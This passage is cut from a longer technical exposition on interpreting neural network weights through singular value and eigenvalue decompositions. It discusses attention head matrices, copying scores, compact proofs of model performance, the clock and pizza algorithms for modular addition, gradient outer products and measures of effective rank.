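A softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. The unembedding matrix U converts the result into logits, so the head's direct contribution to the logits at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (U W_O W_V E)xⱼ.

In the first formula, EᵀW_QᵀW_K E is the query-key matrix, whose entry (a, b) measures how strongly token a attends to token b. In the second, U W_O W_V E is the output-value matrix, whose entry (c, b) is how much the head would add to the logit of token c if it attended only to token b.

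Both matrices are exact products of weights, so we can decompose each one exactly, even though the softmax between them makes the head nonlinear. We do not average the query-key matrix with its transpose, because the query and key tokens are separate inputs. The attention weights again do not uniquely determine the scores, since adding an amount that depends only on the query token to all of its scores leaves the softmax output unchanged.

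Neither matrix can have a rank above d. In GPT-2 Small, for example, d is 64 and the internal vectors have 768 entries, so each matrix has at most 64 singular directions with nonzero singular values, however large the vocabulary is. As in a bilinear layer, different stored weights can give the same matrices. For any invertible matrix B, replacing W_V by BW_V and W_O by W_O B⁻¹ leaves the output-value matrix unchanged, and a similar replacement of W_Q and W_K preserves the query-key matrix.

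The formulas assume that the head reads token embeddings directly. Biases and position embeddings add terms, and in models with rotary position encoding the query-key matrix depends on the distance between the two tokens. From the second layer on, a head reads vectors that earlier layers have altered. Researchers who study deep models therefore usually leave out E and U and decompose W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which act on the internal vectors.

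### Testing whether a head copies

Many heads appear to copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. If v is an eigenvector of the output-value matrix with a positive eigenvalue, then attending to the mixture of tokens in v raises the logits of the same mixture. To identify copying heads with a single number, Elhage and colleagues divided the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying.

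Elhage and colleagues regarded positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the effect of a token on its own logit. A positive sum therefore means that tokens raise their own logits on average, but some tokens can still lower theirs, as in the example with eigenvalues 1 and 2 at the start. The researchers also considered the diagonal itself, and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures gave consistent results, but the researchers did not consider any of the measures a fully robust definition of copying.

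Eigenvalues can also miss most of what a matrix does. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and the output-value matrix is

[[0, 100], [0, 0]].

In a two-token example, attending to the second token raises the logit of the first by 100, and attending to the first does nothing. The head's matrix is therefore [[0, 100], [0, 0]]. Applying it twice gives zero, so both eigenvalues are 0. The only nonzero singular value is 100, with input direction (0, 1) and output direction (1, 0), and these describe the matrix completely. The same would happen in a head that raised the logit of a capital when it attended to the country's name, if attending to capitals had no effect. All its eigenvalues would be zero, no matter how strong the association was.

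The copying score is undefined here because it divides zero by zero, and small changes to the matrix can give it almost any value. If we put 0.01 in both diagonal entries, both eigenvalues are 0.01 and the score is 1, even though attending to the second token raises its own logit by 0.01 and the other token's by 100. If we instead put 0.01 in the bottom-left entry, the eigenvalues become +1 and −1 and the score is 0. The singular values barely change in either case.

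The SVD gives a stricter score. The sum of the diagonal entries also equals Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·vᵢ), which compares each output direction with its matching input direction. Dividing this sum by the sum of the singular values gives 1 only if the matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The false copier above scores 0.0002. The matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 scores 0.51, which better describes a head that copies one token and suppresses the other.

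### A head that finds the largest number

For one small task, the two matrices explain almost everything the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest of K numbers, mainly using K = 4 and whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its internal vectors had 32 entries. They trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs was 99.92%.

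Gross and colleagues folded the average position embedding into the token embeddings and took the SVD of the resulting query-key matrix. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the second largest about 13. The rank is at most 32, so the largest singular value accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the matrix is close to a single outer product σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

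The query-side singular vector u₁ has nearly the same value, 0.124, in every entry, very close to the 1/√64 of a constant unit vector, so the score hardly depends on which number is in the query position. The key-side singular vector v₁ increases steadily with the size of the number. After division by √d, the score rises by 1.24 on average from one number to the next, so each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much attention as the number below it.

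This slope is just steep enough for the maximum to get more than half the attention on the hardest inputs, which contain the maximum once and the next number down three times, such as 63, 62, 62 and 62. The ratio between neighbours has to exceed 3 for this to happen, and with a ratio of 3.4 the maximum gets about 53%.

The output-value matrix then copies the numbers the head attends to. Its diagonal entries exceed the other entries by about 22 on average, and the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all numbers above about 7. Only about one input in 10,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers. With these averages, even in the hardest case, where the right answer receives 53% of the attention, its logit is about 1.5 higher than its neighbour's.

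The other parts of the network matter little. Setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path from the last token to the logits, which bypasses the head, contributes very little.

### From singular values to guarantees

Gross and colleagues wanted to turn this explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input is always one way to prove this, but the computation required grows exponentially with K. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, and errors or gaps in the explanation should lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

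The first shortcut uses the structure of the head without any SVD. Because attention takes a weighted average, in the worst inputs every number other than the maximum and the last one is a copy of either the maximum or one further number. If the network gets these inputs right, it also gets mixed inputs made from the same numbers right. The proof therefore has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

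Shorter proofs treat the numbers in pairs and assume the worst about everything they do not check. They also require a gap between the maximum and the other numbers, and count inputs with a smaller gap as failures. If the gap always had to be at least 6, a proof could certify at most 72% of inputs, even for a perfect network.

The next step is to replace the query-key matrix with its first singular direction and bound the remainder. The SVD gives a simple bound. If the largest singular value of the remainder is σ, the remainder can change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most √2·σ. With σ = 13, this is 3.25 after dividing by √32. The true scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.24, so a proof using this bound cannot rule out that a number two below the maximum gets more attention than the maximum. Gross and colleagues obtained better results by tracking the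 differences within the rows of the factors. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs, complete query-key matrix | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, low-rank query-key matrix, remainder limited by row differences | 2²² | 67.5% |
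| Pairs, low-rank query-key matrix, remainder limited by SVD alone | 2²² | 28.4% |

With a good limit on the remainder, the low-rank approximation lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points. With the SVD limit, it lowers the guarantee by more than 40 points, although the remainder holds less than 0.01% of the energy. Treating the direct path in the same way reduced the guarantee to 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, because of a part that has almost no effect on what the network does.

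The problem grows when several approximations follow one another. Gross and colleagues also tried a rank-one approximation of each factor of the query-key matrix, rather than of the finished product. Each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors line up in the most harmful way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real network the errors mostly do not line up. Proving this without multiplying out the matrices would require explaining why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable explanation exists.

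The guarantees still reflected something about the explanation. For proofs of the same length, networks tended to get better guarantees when their first singular value was larger relative to the second. This ratio accounted for 41% of the variance in the guarantee among proofs that used SVD for the remainder.

The low-rank approximation did not shorten the whole proof, as the table shows, because the output-value matrix still had to be multiplied out. Gross and colleagues found no compact description of how that matrix copies, and SVD is unlikely to provide one. A perfect copier would be a multiple of the 64×64 identity matrix, but this head can only produce a matrix of rank 32. The identity matrix's singular values are all equal, so SVD cannot single out 32 directions to keep.

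### When singular vectors match features

Heads in large language models have no known correct operator to compare them with, so researchers have instead asked whether the singular vectors correspond to features. A feature is a direction that represents a recognisable property of a token, such as being a person's name. It isn't obvious that singular vectors would correspond to features, because they have to be perpendicular to one another and features don't.

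Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out conditions under which they should match. In their model, each token is a sum of features, and the head has to attend when feature x₁ is present in the query token and feature y₁ in the key token. They proved that training then leads to a query-key matrix of rank one, with singular vectors proportional to

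Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁,

where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features of query tokens, and Σ_Y is the same for key tokens. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix and the singular vectors equal the features exactly.

Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from the features. For example, suppose the query tokens have only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives a singular vector along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37° away from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. This direction lets the head detect x₁ without reacting to x₂, but someone who took it for the feature itself would be wrong about how the model represents x₁.

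In simulations that trained the features together with the head, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, the relevant features became perpendicular to the rest, and all 20 pairs matched singular vectors. The required scores ranged from 26 down to 7, with no two pairs equally important, so degeneracy was not a problem.

The features of a real model are not directly observable, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the SVD account for most of the attention to a token, as they should if the singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each relevant head, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended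 token, which removes anything that depends only on the query.

In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, one to four singular directions were typically enough to reach this difference. The effect developed during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed it, so it depends on the directions, not just on how quickly the singular values fall off. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the directions with large singular values would often have discarded the ones the head was using.

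The count of one to four may somewhat understate how many terms matter. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and the terms can have either sign. If the terms are 5, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 3 and the first term alone reaches it, although the others are far from negligible. The main experiments also did not test the effect of changing any singular direction in a real model.

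### Interventions on singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) intervened on singular directions in GPT-2 Small. They took the SVD of W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V for every head, with the biases included as an extra row or column, and also decomposed the MLP weight matrices. They gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They removed switched-off directions from the query-key matrices. In the output-value matrices and the MLPs, they instead gave those directions input from a slightly altered sentence with a different correct answer.

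For indirect object identification, they kept about 9% of the directions. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and the exact-match rate was 77%. For a task with "he" and "she", they kept only about 3%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. The method did worse on a task in which the model has to continue with a larger number. There they kept about 5% of the directions, and the exact-match rate was only 33%. Across the tasks, the selected directions reproduced the model's behaviour much better than directions chosen for having the largest singular values, which agrees with Franco and colleagues' observations.

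The masks show that a small set of directions can be nearly sufficient, but they don't establish what each direction does. Ahmad and colleagues describe several directions in one head that is important for indirect object identification. The seventh gives positive values to names and negative values to actions such as "went" and "gave", while the first responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text. They based these descriptions on the directions' activity on example sentences. In a more direct test on the pronoun task, changing the strength of directions associated with "he" and "she" reversed the predicted pronoun every time. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of the individual directions remains unsettled.

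Directions are easier to name in CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the output-value matrices of heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image network. They projected the singular vectors into the shared space and described each one as a sum of a few text concepts with positive weights. The method needs no images. One head's leading output direction was described by "pink red", "red telephone" and similar phrases, and another's by winter clothes and bare trees. However, SVD does not determine the sign of each pair of vectors, and because the weights must be positive, a vector and its negative get different descriptions.

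Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions by strengthening or weakening individual singular directions in the weights. They report that these edits made the model less reliant on misleading correlations, suppressed unwanted concepts and improved classification without retraining. This is better evidence for the descriptions than their plausibility, because there is no particular reason to expect an edit based on a wrong description to produce the intended change.

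An intervention test can also be too easy to pass. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut the weight matrices of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block. All 182 combinations of layer and matrix passed their tests. They used interventions only on the two kinds of matrix that write into the model's main internal vectors, the attention output matrix W_O and the last matrix of each MLP. They added a singular direction to those vectors and compared the change in the logits with the change predicted from the unembedding matrix alone. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass, and they exempted the first six layers. For W_O, the correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.55 from the seventh layer onwards and reached about 0.75 in the last layer.

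Even a high correlation would show only that the direction affects the logits predictably, and a direction that no head uses could do that too. Manvi and Tajreen also decomposed the query, key, value and output weights separately. This is a problem because the singular vectors of these factors can change while the head computes exactly the same thing, as the replacement of W_O by W_O B⁻¹ shows.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied SVD to the MLPs of GPT-2 models instead of the attention heads. They treat each singular direction as a detector of input patterns paired with an effect on the output, and propose a measure of that direction's direct causal contribution to a prediction. A nonlinearity separates the weight matrices in an MLP, so their product is not the learned operator, unlike W_O W_V in an attention head.

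## Estimating an operator in ReLU and gated networks

A ReLU unit outputs w·x when this number is positive and 0 otherwise. In a layer of such units without biases, doubling the input x doubles every output but quadruples xᵀQx. Therefore, no matrix Q can reproduce an output of the layer on all inputs unless that output is always zero.

Many current language models use gated layers such as SwiGLU, which come closer to a bilinear layer. A SwiGLU unit multiplies w·x by Swish(v·x), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its output is

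(w·x)(v·x)s, with s = 1/(1 + exp(−v·x)).

Without s, this would be a bilinear unit. But s depends on the input, and is 0.88 when v·x is 2 and 0.12 when v·x is −2. The same two features can therefore interact seven times as strongly in one input as in another, but an interaction matrix has only one entry for them.

Researchers who want a matrix anyway can record the network's outputs on every input, average its gradients over a data set, or retrain the network until it has an exact interaction matrix.

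### Tabulating the logits

On a task with finitely many inputs, we can decompose the table of logits for each answer, as described earlier, whatever the activation function.

The table completely describes the network's outputs on the task, but it does not determine how the network computes them or what it would output for other inputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and a unit that computes x₁x₂ have the same table on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), since both output 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three. For the input (1/2, 1/2), the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1/4.

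The other limit is the number of logits. Addition modulo 59 has 59³, or 205,379, logits, but pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 125 trillion.

### The clock and the pizza

Two proposed algorithms for modular addition show how much we can learn from a table. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer ReLU transformers on addition modulo 59. Their Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so attention could only add the two embeddings. Both models learned to place the numbers on circles, with the number a at angle θa, where θ = 2πf/p as before.

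The clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. It multiplies coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle θ(a + b), and gives answer c the logit cos(θ(a + b − c)). The pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points instead:

½(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb) = cos(θ(a − b)/2) · (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at angle θ(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|. The network still has to double the angle, which also removes the ambiguity because opposite directions have the same doubled angle.

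Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values are enough for this step, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. (At 22.5°, the two sides are 0.54 and 0.71.) ReLU units can compute absolute values because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The researchers confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, but this didn't show how the MLP does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration.

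The idea behind such an integral is fairly simple. Suppose the midpoint has distance r and angle t, and each hidden unit measures it along its own direction φ and has the weight cos(2φ − θc) to answer c. With many evenly spread directions, the sum over units approaches a multiple of

∫ ReLU(r cos(t − φ)) cos(2φ − θc) dφ = (2/3) r cos(2t − θc),

where the integral covers a full circle. Since 2t is θ(a + b) up to a whole turn, this is the required answer. The distance r appears in front because ReLU without biases scales with its input. The pizza's logits are therefore proportional to

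|cos(πf(a − b)/p)| cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the pizza unreliable when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, where it can fall to 0.027 for p = 59. Model A's three main frequencies, 17, 3 and 44, reach this minimum when a and b differ by 26, 10 and 2 respectively. At each of these differences, at least one of the other two frequencies has a factor above 0.5. Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, and 91.4% when they kept three. Model B needed only three circles to answer every pair correctly.

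### How the extra factor changes the spectrum

Expanding the factor in cosines gives

|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| = 0.637 + 0.424 cos(θ(a − b)) − 0.085 cos(2θ(a − b)) + …

Multiplying this by cos(θ(a + b − c)) turns the pizza's table into

0.637 cos(θ(a + b − c)) + 0.212 [cos(θ(2a − c)) + cos(θ(2b − c))] + smaller terms.

The first term is the clock's table scaled to 64%. The bracket contains two scores that each depend on only one input. They resemble the false peaks at twice each input in the formula of He and colleagues, whose network also had the same weights for both inputs.

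A clock matrix with one frequency and amplitude 1 has two nonzero eigenvalues. The pizza has four large ones. For p = 59, they compare as follows:

| Source of the eigenvalues | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of frequency f | ±29.5 | ±18.9 |
| Single-input scores, which pair frequency 2f with the constant | 0 | ±8.9 |
| All others | 0 | below 0.6 in size |

The second pair holds about 18% of the pizza's energy. Subtracting the matrix's row and column averages removes almost all of this pair and leaves a matrix very close to a smaller clock. However, the single-input scores removed by this subtraction differ from answer to answer, so the softmax does not cancel them. They also produce most of the dependence on a − b.

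The trained networks showed this difference. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect pizza table.

Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures for classifying networks automatically. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It can be computed from the table alone, and was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to changes in the two embeddings, and was 99.4% for Model A and 33.4% for Model B. Computing it requires access to the network's internals, and constant attention makes Model A's result almost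 inevitable.

They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two models and found a fairly sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. But the comparison applies only to networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

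### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. They looked at the hidden units of the first layer before ReLU, where each unit is close to a sum of two waves,

cos(θa + φ_L) + cos(θb + φ_R).

They grouped the units by frequency and examined each group as a whole. If φ_L equals φ_R in every unit, the group's values depend only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, so the pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the values depend on all four coordinates of the two points, and the pairs form a torus. The clock would require the pairs to lie on a single circle at angle θ(a + b), which a sum of separate waves in a and b cannot produce.

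In the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in such a group. Both networks had discs, as did an MLP that adds the two embeddings. An MLP that concatenates the embeddings had a torus, with four components that each explained about 25% of the variance. The units of the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which was supposed to be characteristic of the pizza network.

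This is good evidence that the clock network does not compute the angle θ(a + b) before its MLP, but it doesn't explain the logits so easily. If a disc fed directly into ReLU units without biases, the logits for that frequency would have to contain the pizza's factor, yet Zhong and colleagues found little dependence on a − b in the logits of their clock example. The eigenvalues could help settle this for a given network, because the pizza's second pair should be about 47% as large as its first.

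The torus also shows why a clock-like table is weak evidence for the clock algorithm. If the phases φ_L and φ_R are independent and evenly spread and the output phases are φ_L + φ_R, the dependence on a − b averages out, as in Gromov's solution, and the logits become proportional to cos(θ(a + b − c)). The network then produces exactly the same table as the clock algorithm by only adding waves and applying ReLU.

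*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* unifies the two accounts at a more abstract level, using the Chinese remainder theorem as a model. With modulus 91, for example, 13 possible answers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. A prime modulus has no such exact groups, but each frequency still gives higher scores to the right answer and the residues near it, when the residues are ordered so that the frequency's wave has a single cycle. Each frequency orders the residues differently, so usually only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

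The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, five random frequencies of equal amplitude are enough for modulus 59 to keep the logit of every wrong answer at least 10% below the top logit with 90% probability. The abstraction covers the clock, the pizza and the torus because it leaves out what distinguishes them, including their different spectra.

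### Averaging the gradients

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) requires neither a finite list of inputs nor a particular architecture. For outputs f_c and data points x₁ to x_n, it is the matrix

G = (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_c ∇f_c(xⱼ) ∇f_c(xⱼ)ᵀ,

where ∇f_c is the vector of derivatives of output c with respect to each input. Its top eigenvectors are the input directions in which small changes affect the outputs most.

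For a bilinear layer, we can compare G directly with the interaction matrices. The gradient of xᵀQ_c x is 2Q_c x. If the entries of x are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, then G = 4 Σ_c Q_c². Squaring and summing the matrices removes the signs of their eigenvalues and the distinction between outputs. For instance, G is the identity matrix for both x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

In modular arithmetic, G can even be identical for addition and subtraction. For the ideal addition operator xᵀM_c y, with the one-hot inputs joined into one vector, the two blocks of G that pair a number with itself are identity matrices. In the block that pairs the first number, a, with the second, b, entry (i, j) is the share of data points for which a − b equals i − j. The entry depends only on i − j, so the block is circulant. For example, if 3% of the training pairs have a difference of 2, the entry is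 0.03 wherever i − j is 2. Over the complete addition table, all differences are equally common, so every entry of the block is 1/p, and the same happens for subtraction.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used this matrix to make a kernel machine learn modular arithmetic. A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. It normally cannot learn which features matter. Mallinar and colleagues measured similarity as (xᵀMx′)², starting with the identity matrix for M. They fitted the machine, calculated G, replaced M with the square root of G, and repeated these steps. They also used a version with a Gaussian measure of similarity.

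They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The machine fitted the training data perfectly in every round. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. Over the same rounds, the block of the matrix that pairs the two numbers became circulant or anti-circulant. For multiplication and division, this pattern appeared only after reordering the residues by discrete logarithm.

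The pattern began to form before the accuracy improved. Mallinar and colleagues measured how much the entries varied along each wrapped diagonal of the block, relative to the sum of all the block's squared entries. This number fell almost steadily during the first 10 rounds, including those in which the test error had not yet changed. Neural networks with squared activations showed the same sequence.

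To test whether the structure itself helps, the researchers filled a circulant block with random numbers, transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine without feature learning. This machine did better on addition and multiplication than machines that had to learn the structure. Forcing the blocks to be circulant during the normal feature-learning procedure also made the machines generalise sooner. When neural networks were trained on 17.5% of the pairs, those with transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within several hundred epochs, while those with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

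The random blocks are strong evidence that the circulant pattern matters and that the particular numbers in it mostly don't. The matrix G thus seems better suited to finding a symmetry of the task than to recovering the operator. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine can carry out modular subtraction by the Fourier method, but their proof uses a separate matrix for each answer, while the experiments used one shared matrix. The matrices in the proof are the ideal interaction matrices for the joined inputs, up to a factor of 2.

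G has an advantage over matrices built from a single layer's stored weights because it depends only on the function and the data. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights can change W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first weight matrix, without changing the function. Still, in the networks with squared activations, G's square root had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with W₁ᵀW₁.

### Removing the gate's nonlinearity

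A gated layer already multiplies two linear maps of its input, so one can also turn it into a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues did this with a parameter β in the Swish function,

Swish_β(z) = z/(1 + exp(−βz)).

With β = 1, this is the function used in SwiGLU. With β = 0, it is z/2, and the layer becomes exactly bilinear. For small β, each unit differs from a bilinear one mainly by the cubic term β(w·x)(v·x)²/4.

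They applied the method to TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters already trained on 3 trillion tokens. Over the first 120 million tokens of additional training, they lowered β steadily from 1 to 0. They then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million tokens. For comparison, they gave the original architecture the same additional training with β held at 1.

The converted model ended with a loss about 0.05 higher, or roughly 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still narrowing. The conversion ran on a single GPU and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. Pearce and colleagues had tried only one schedule for β, and they expected longer training and a better schedule to reduce the gap further.

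After the conversion, the interaction matrices of each MLP are exact, but they describe the converted model. Similar loss does not guarantee that the MLPs still combine the same features, since 400 million tokens of training can rearrange some of them. To explain the original TinyLlama, one would still have to compare the two models' behaviour in detail. The attention softmax and the normalisation layers also remain, so the model as a whole is not polynomial. The method does not work for an ordinary ReLU layer because the layer has no second factor, and removing its nonlinearity would leave a linear map, which cannot multiply its inputs together.

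### Does the activation function change the solution?

If networks learned the same operator regardless of their activation function, results from bilinear networks would apply more widely. Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this idea on addition modulo 97.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared ReLU, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in four-layer MLPs trained on 20% of the pairs. In one setting, all five GELU networks generalised an average of 45,600 steps after fitting the training data, while the five ReLU networks took an average of 196,800. In another, with stronger weight decay and a smaller width, two of five ReLU networks and three of five tanh networks generalised, but no GELU network did.

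The learned embeddings looked more alike. The five strongest frequencies held 74.7% of the embedding's energy in a GELU network and 75.6% in a ReLU network. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function changes how quickly a network reaches a solution but not which solution it reaches. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one network of each kind and a single summary of the embedding. The two networks shared only two of their five strongest frequencies, and networks with different logits could have equally concentrated embeddings. All the MLPs also added the two embeddings before the first layer, which restricted the available solutions.

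In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on one-hot inputs. The input weights of most units followed square waves instead of cosines, with nearly all values close to one of two levels. The square waves were approximate. In the widest networks, the component at three times the main frequency reached 22% of the main component's size, compared with 33% in a perfect square wave. GELU, tanh and squared activations did not produce this shape.

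Square input waves suit ReLU slightly better than cosines do. Swaroop built networks by hand from waves with random phases, setting each unit's output phase to the sum of its two input phases. With 64 hidden units and ReLU, accuracy was 44% for square input waves and 37% for cosines. With squared activations, cosines did better, reaching 96% compared with 80% for square waves.

These different weights can still express the same operator. Swaroop assumed cosine output weights and calculated the average contribution of a ReLU unit to the logit of answer c. It was 0.135 cos(θ(a + b − c)) for cosine input weights and 0.203 cos(θ(a + b − c)) for square ones. In a wide enough network, the two versions would have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues would differ only by a common factor. An analyst who looked only at the input weights might wrongly infer two different algorithms.

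The relation between the phases also depended little on the activation function. It held almost exactly for ReLU, GELU and SiLU (Swish with β = 1), and for squared activations once Swaroop excluded units with input weights near zero. In tanh networks, the output phase was often off by half a turn. This reverses the sign of the wave, so these networks evidently combine their units differently.

Swaroop then used the phases to look for a solution in networks that had failed to generalise. The procedure keeps only each hidden unit's main frequency and three phases, and uses them to build an idealised unit with square input waves and a cosine output wave. For networks trained with 30% of the labels wrong, this raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 0.40% to 95.8%. For networks that had only just memorised correctly labelled training pairs, it raised accuracy from essentially zero to 85%. Random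 weights put through the same procedure gave only chance accuracy, so the procedure does not create the solution by itself.

The original and idealised networks still have different operators. A table of the noisy network's logits would correctly describe a network that fails on unseen pairs. The idealised network gives every unit the same amplitude and removes the irregular parts of the weights, which presumably include much of what the original had memorised. Most of the recovery comes from the phases and frequencies, since replacing the square waves in the input weights with cosines still gave 94.3%.

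## What rank, energy and entropy do and do not measure

A network for addition modulo 97 has 97 interaction matrices, each with up to 97 singular values. To compare networks, researchers often reduce a spectrum to a single number, such as its effective rank or entropy. These numbers are hard to interpret without baselines, because the architecture, the task and noise all affect them.

### Definitions of effective rank

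So far, effective rank has meant the number of singular directions needed to reach a stated share of the energy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which includes a 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues, uses an entropy instead. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all, pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ, and computes

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is 0 when only one singular value is nonzero, and ln n when n of them are equal and the rest are zero, so exp(H) works as a count of directions. Two other common measures are the stable rank, which divides the energy by the largest squared singular value, and the participation ratio, which divides the square of the energy by the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values.

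The matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 3 at the 90% threshold. Its exp(H) is 3.5, its participation ratio 1.7 and its stable rank 1.3. Two papers that use different measures could therefore report quite different effective ranks for the same network.

To compare layers, Yunis and colleagues divide the entropy H by the rank R. This can mislead because the result depends on the number of singular values as well as how even they are. A matrix with 128 equal singular values scores ln(128)/128, or 0.038, and one with 512 scores 0.012, although both spectra are perfectly even. Dividing by ln R, the maximum of H, would give 1 in both cases.

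### Baselines for a spectrum

The width of a network can limit the rank. If the embedding turns each residue into 32 numbers and a bilinear layer multiplies a linear map of one embedding by a linear map of the other, every interaction matrix has the form EᵀWE, where W is 32×32, so its rank cannot exceed 32 whatever the network learns.

A ReLU network with the same embedding has no such limit. For whole numbers a and b from 0 to 96, the table of a − b has rank 2. The table of ReLU(a − b) has zeros on and above the diagonal and 1s just below it, so its rank is 96.

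The correct operator, the ideal table for the task, gives a second baseline. Analysts often centre a table first by subtracting its row and column averages, which removes scores that depend on only one input. For multiplication modulo 97 and a nonzero answer, the centred ideal table has 95 singular values of 1 and one of 1/97, so it takes 86 directions to reach 90% of the energy.

Random matrices provide a third. Suppose the entries of a large n×n matrix are independent random numbers with variance 1, and we divide the matrix by √n. According to a theorem that Bordenave and Chafaï (2011) present in *Around the circular law*, the singular values then follow the density

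√(4 − x²)/π, for x between 0 and 2,

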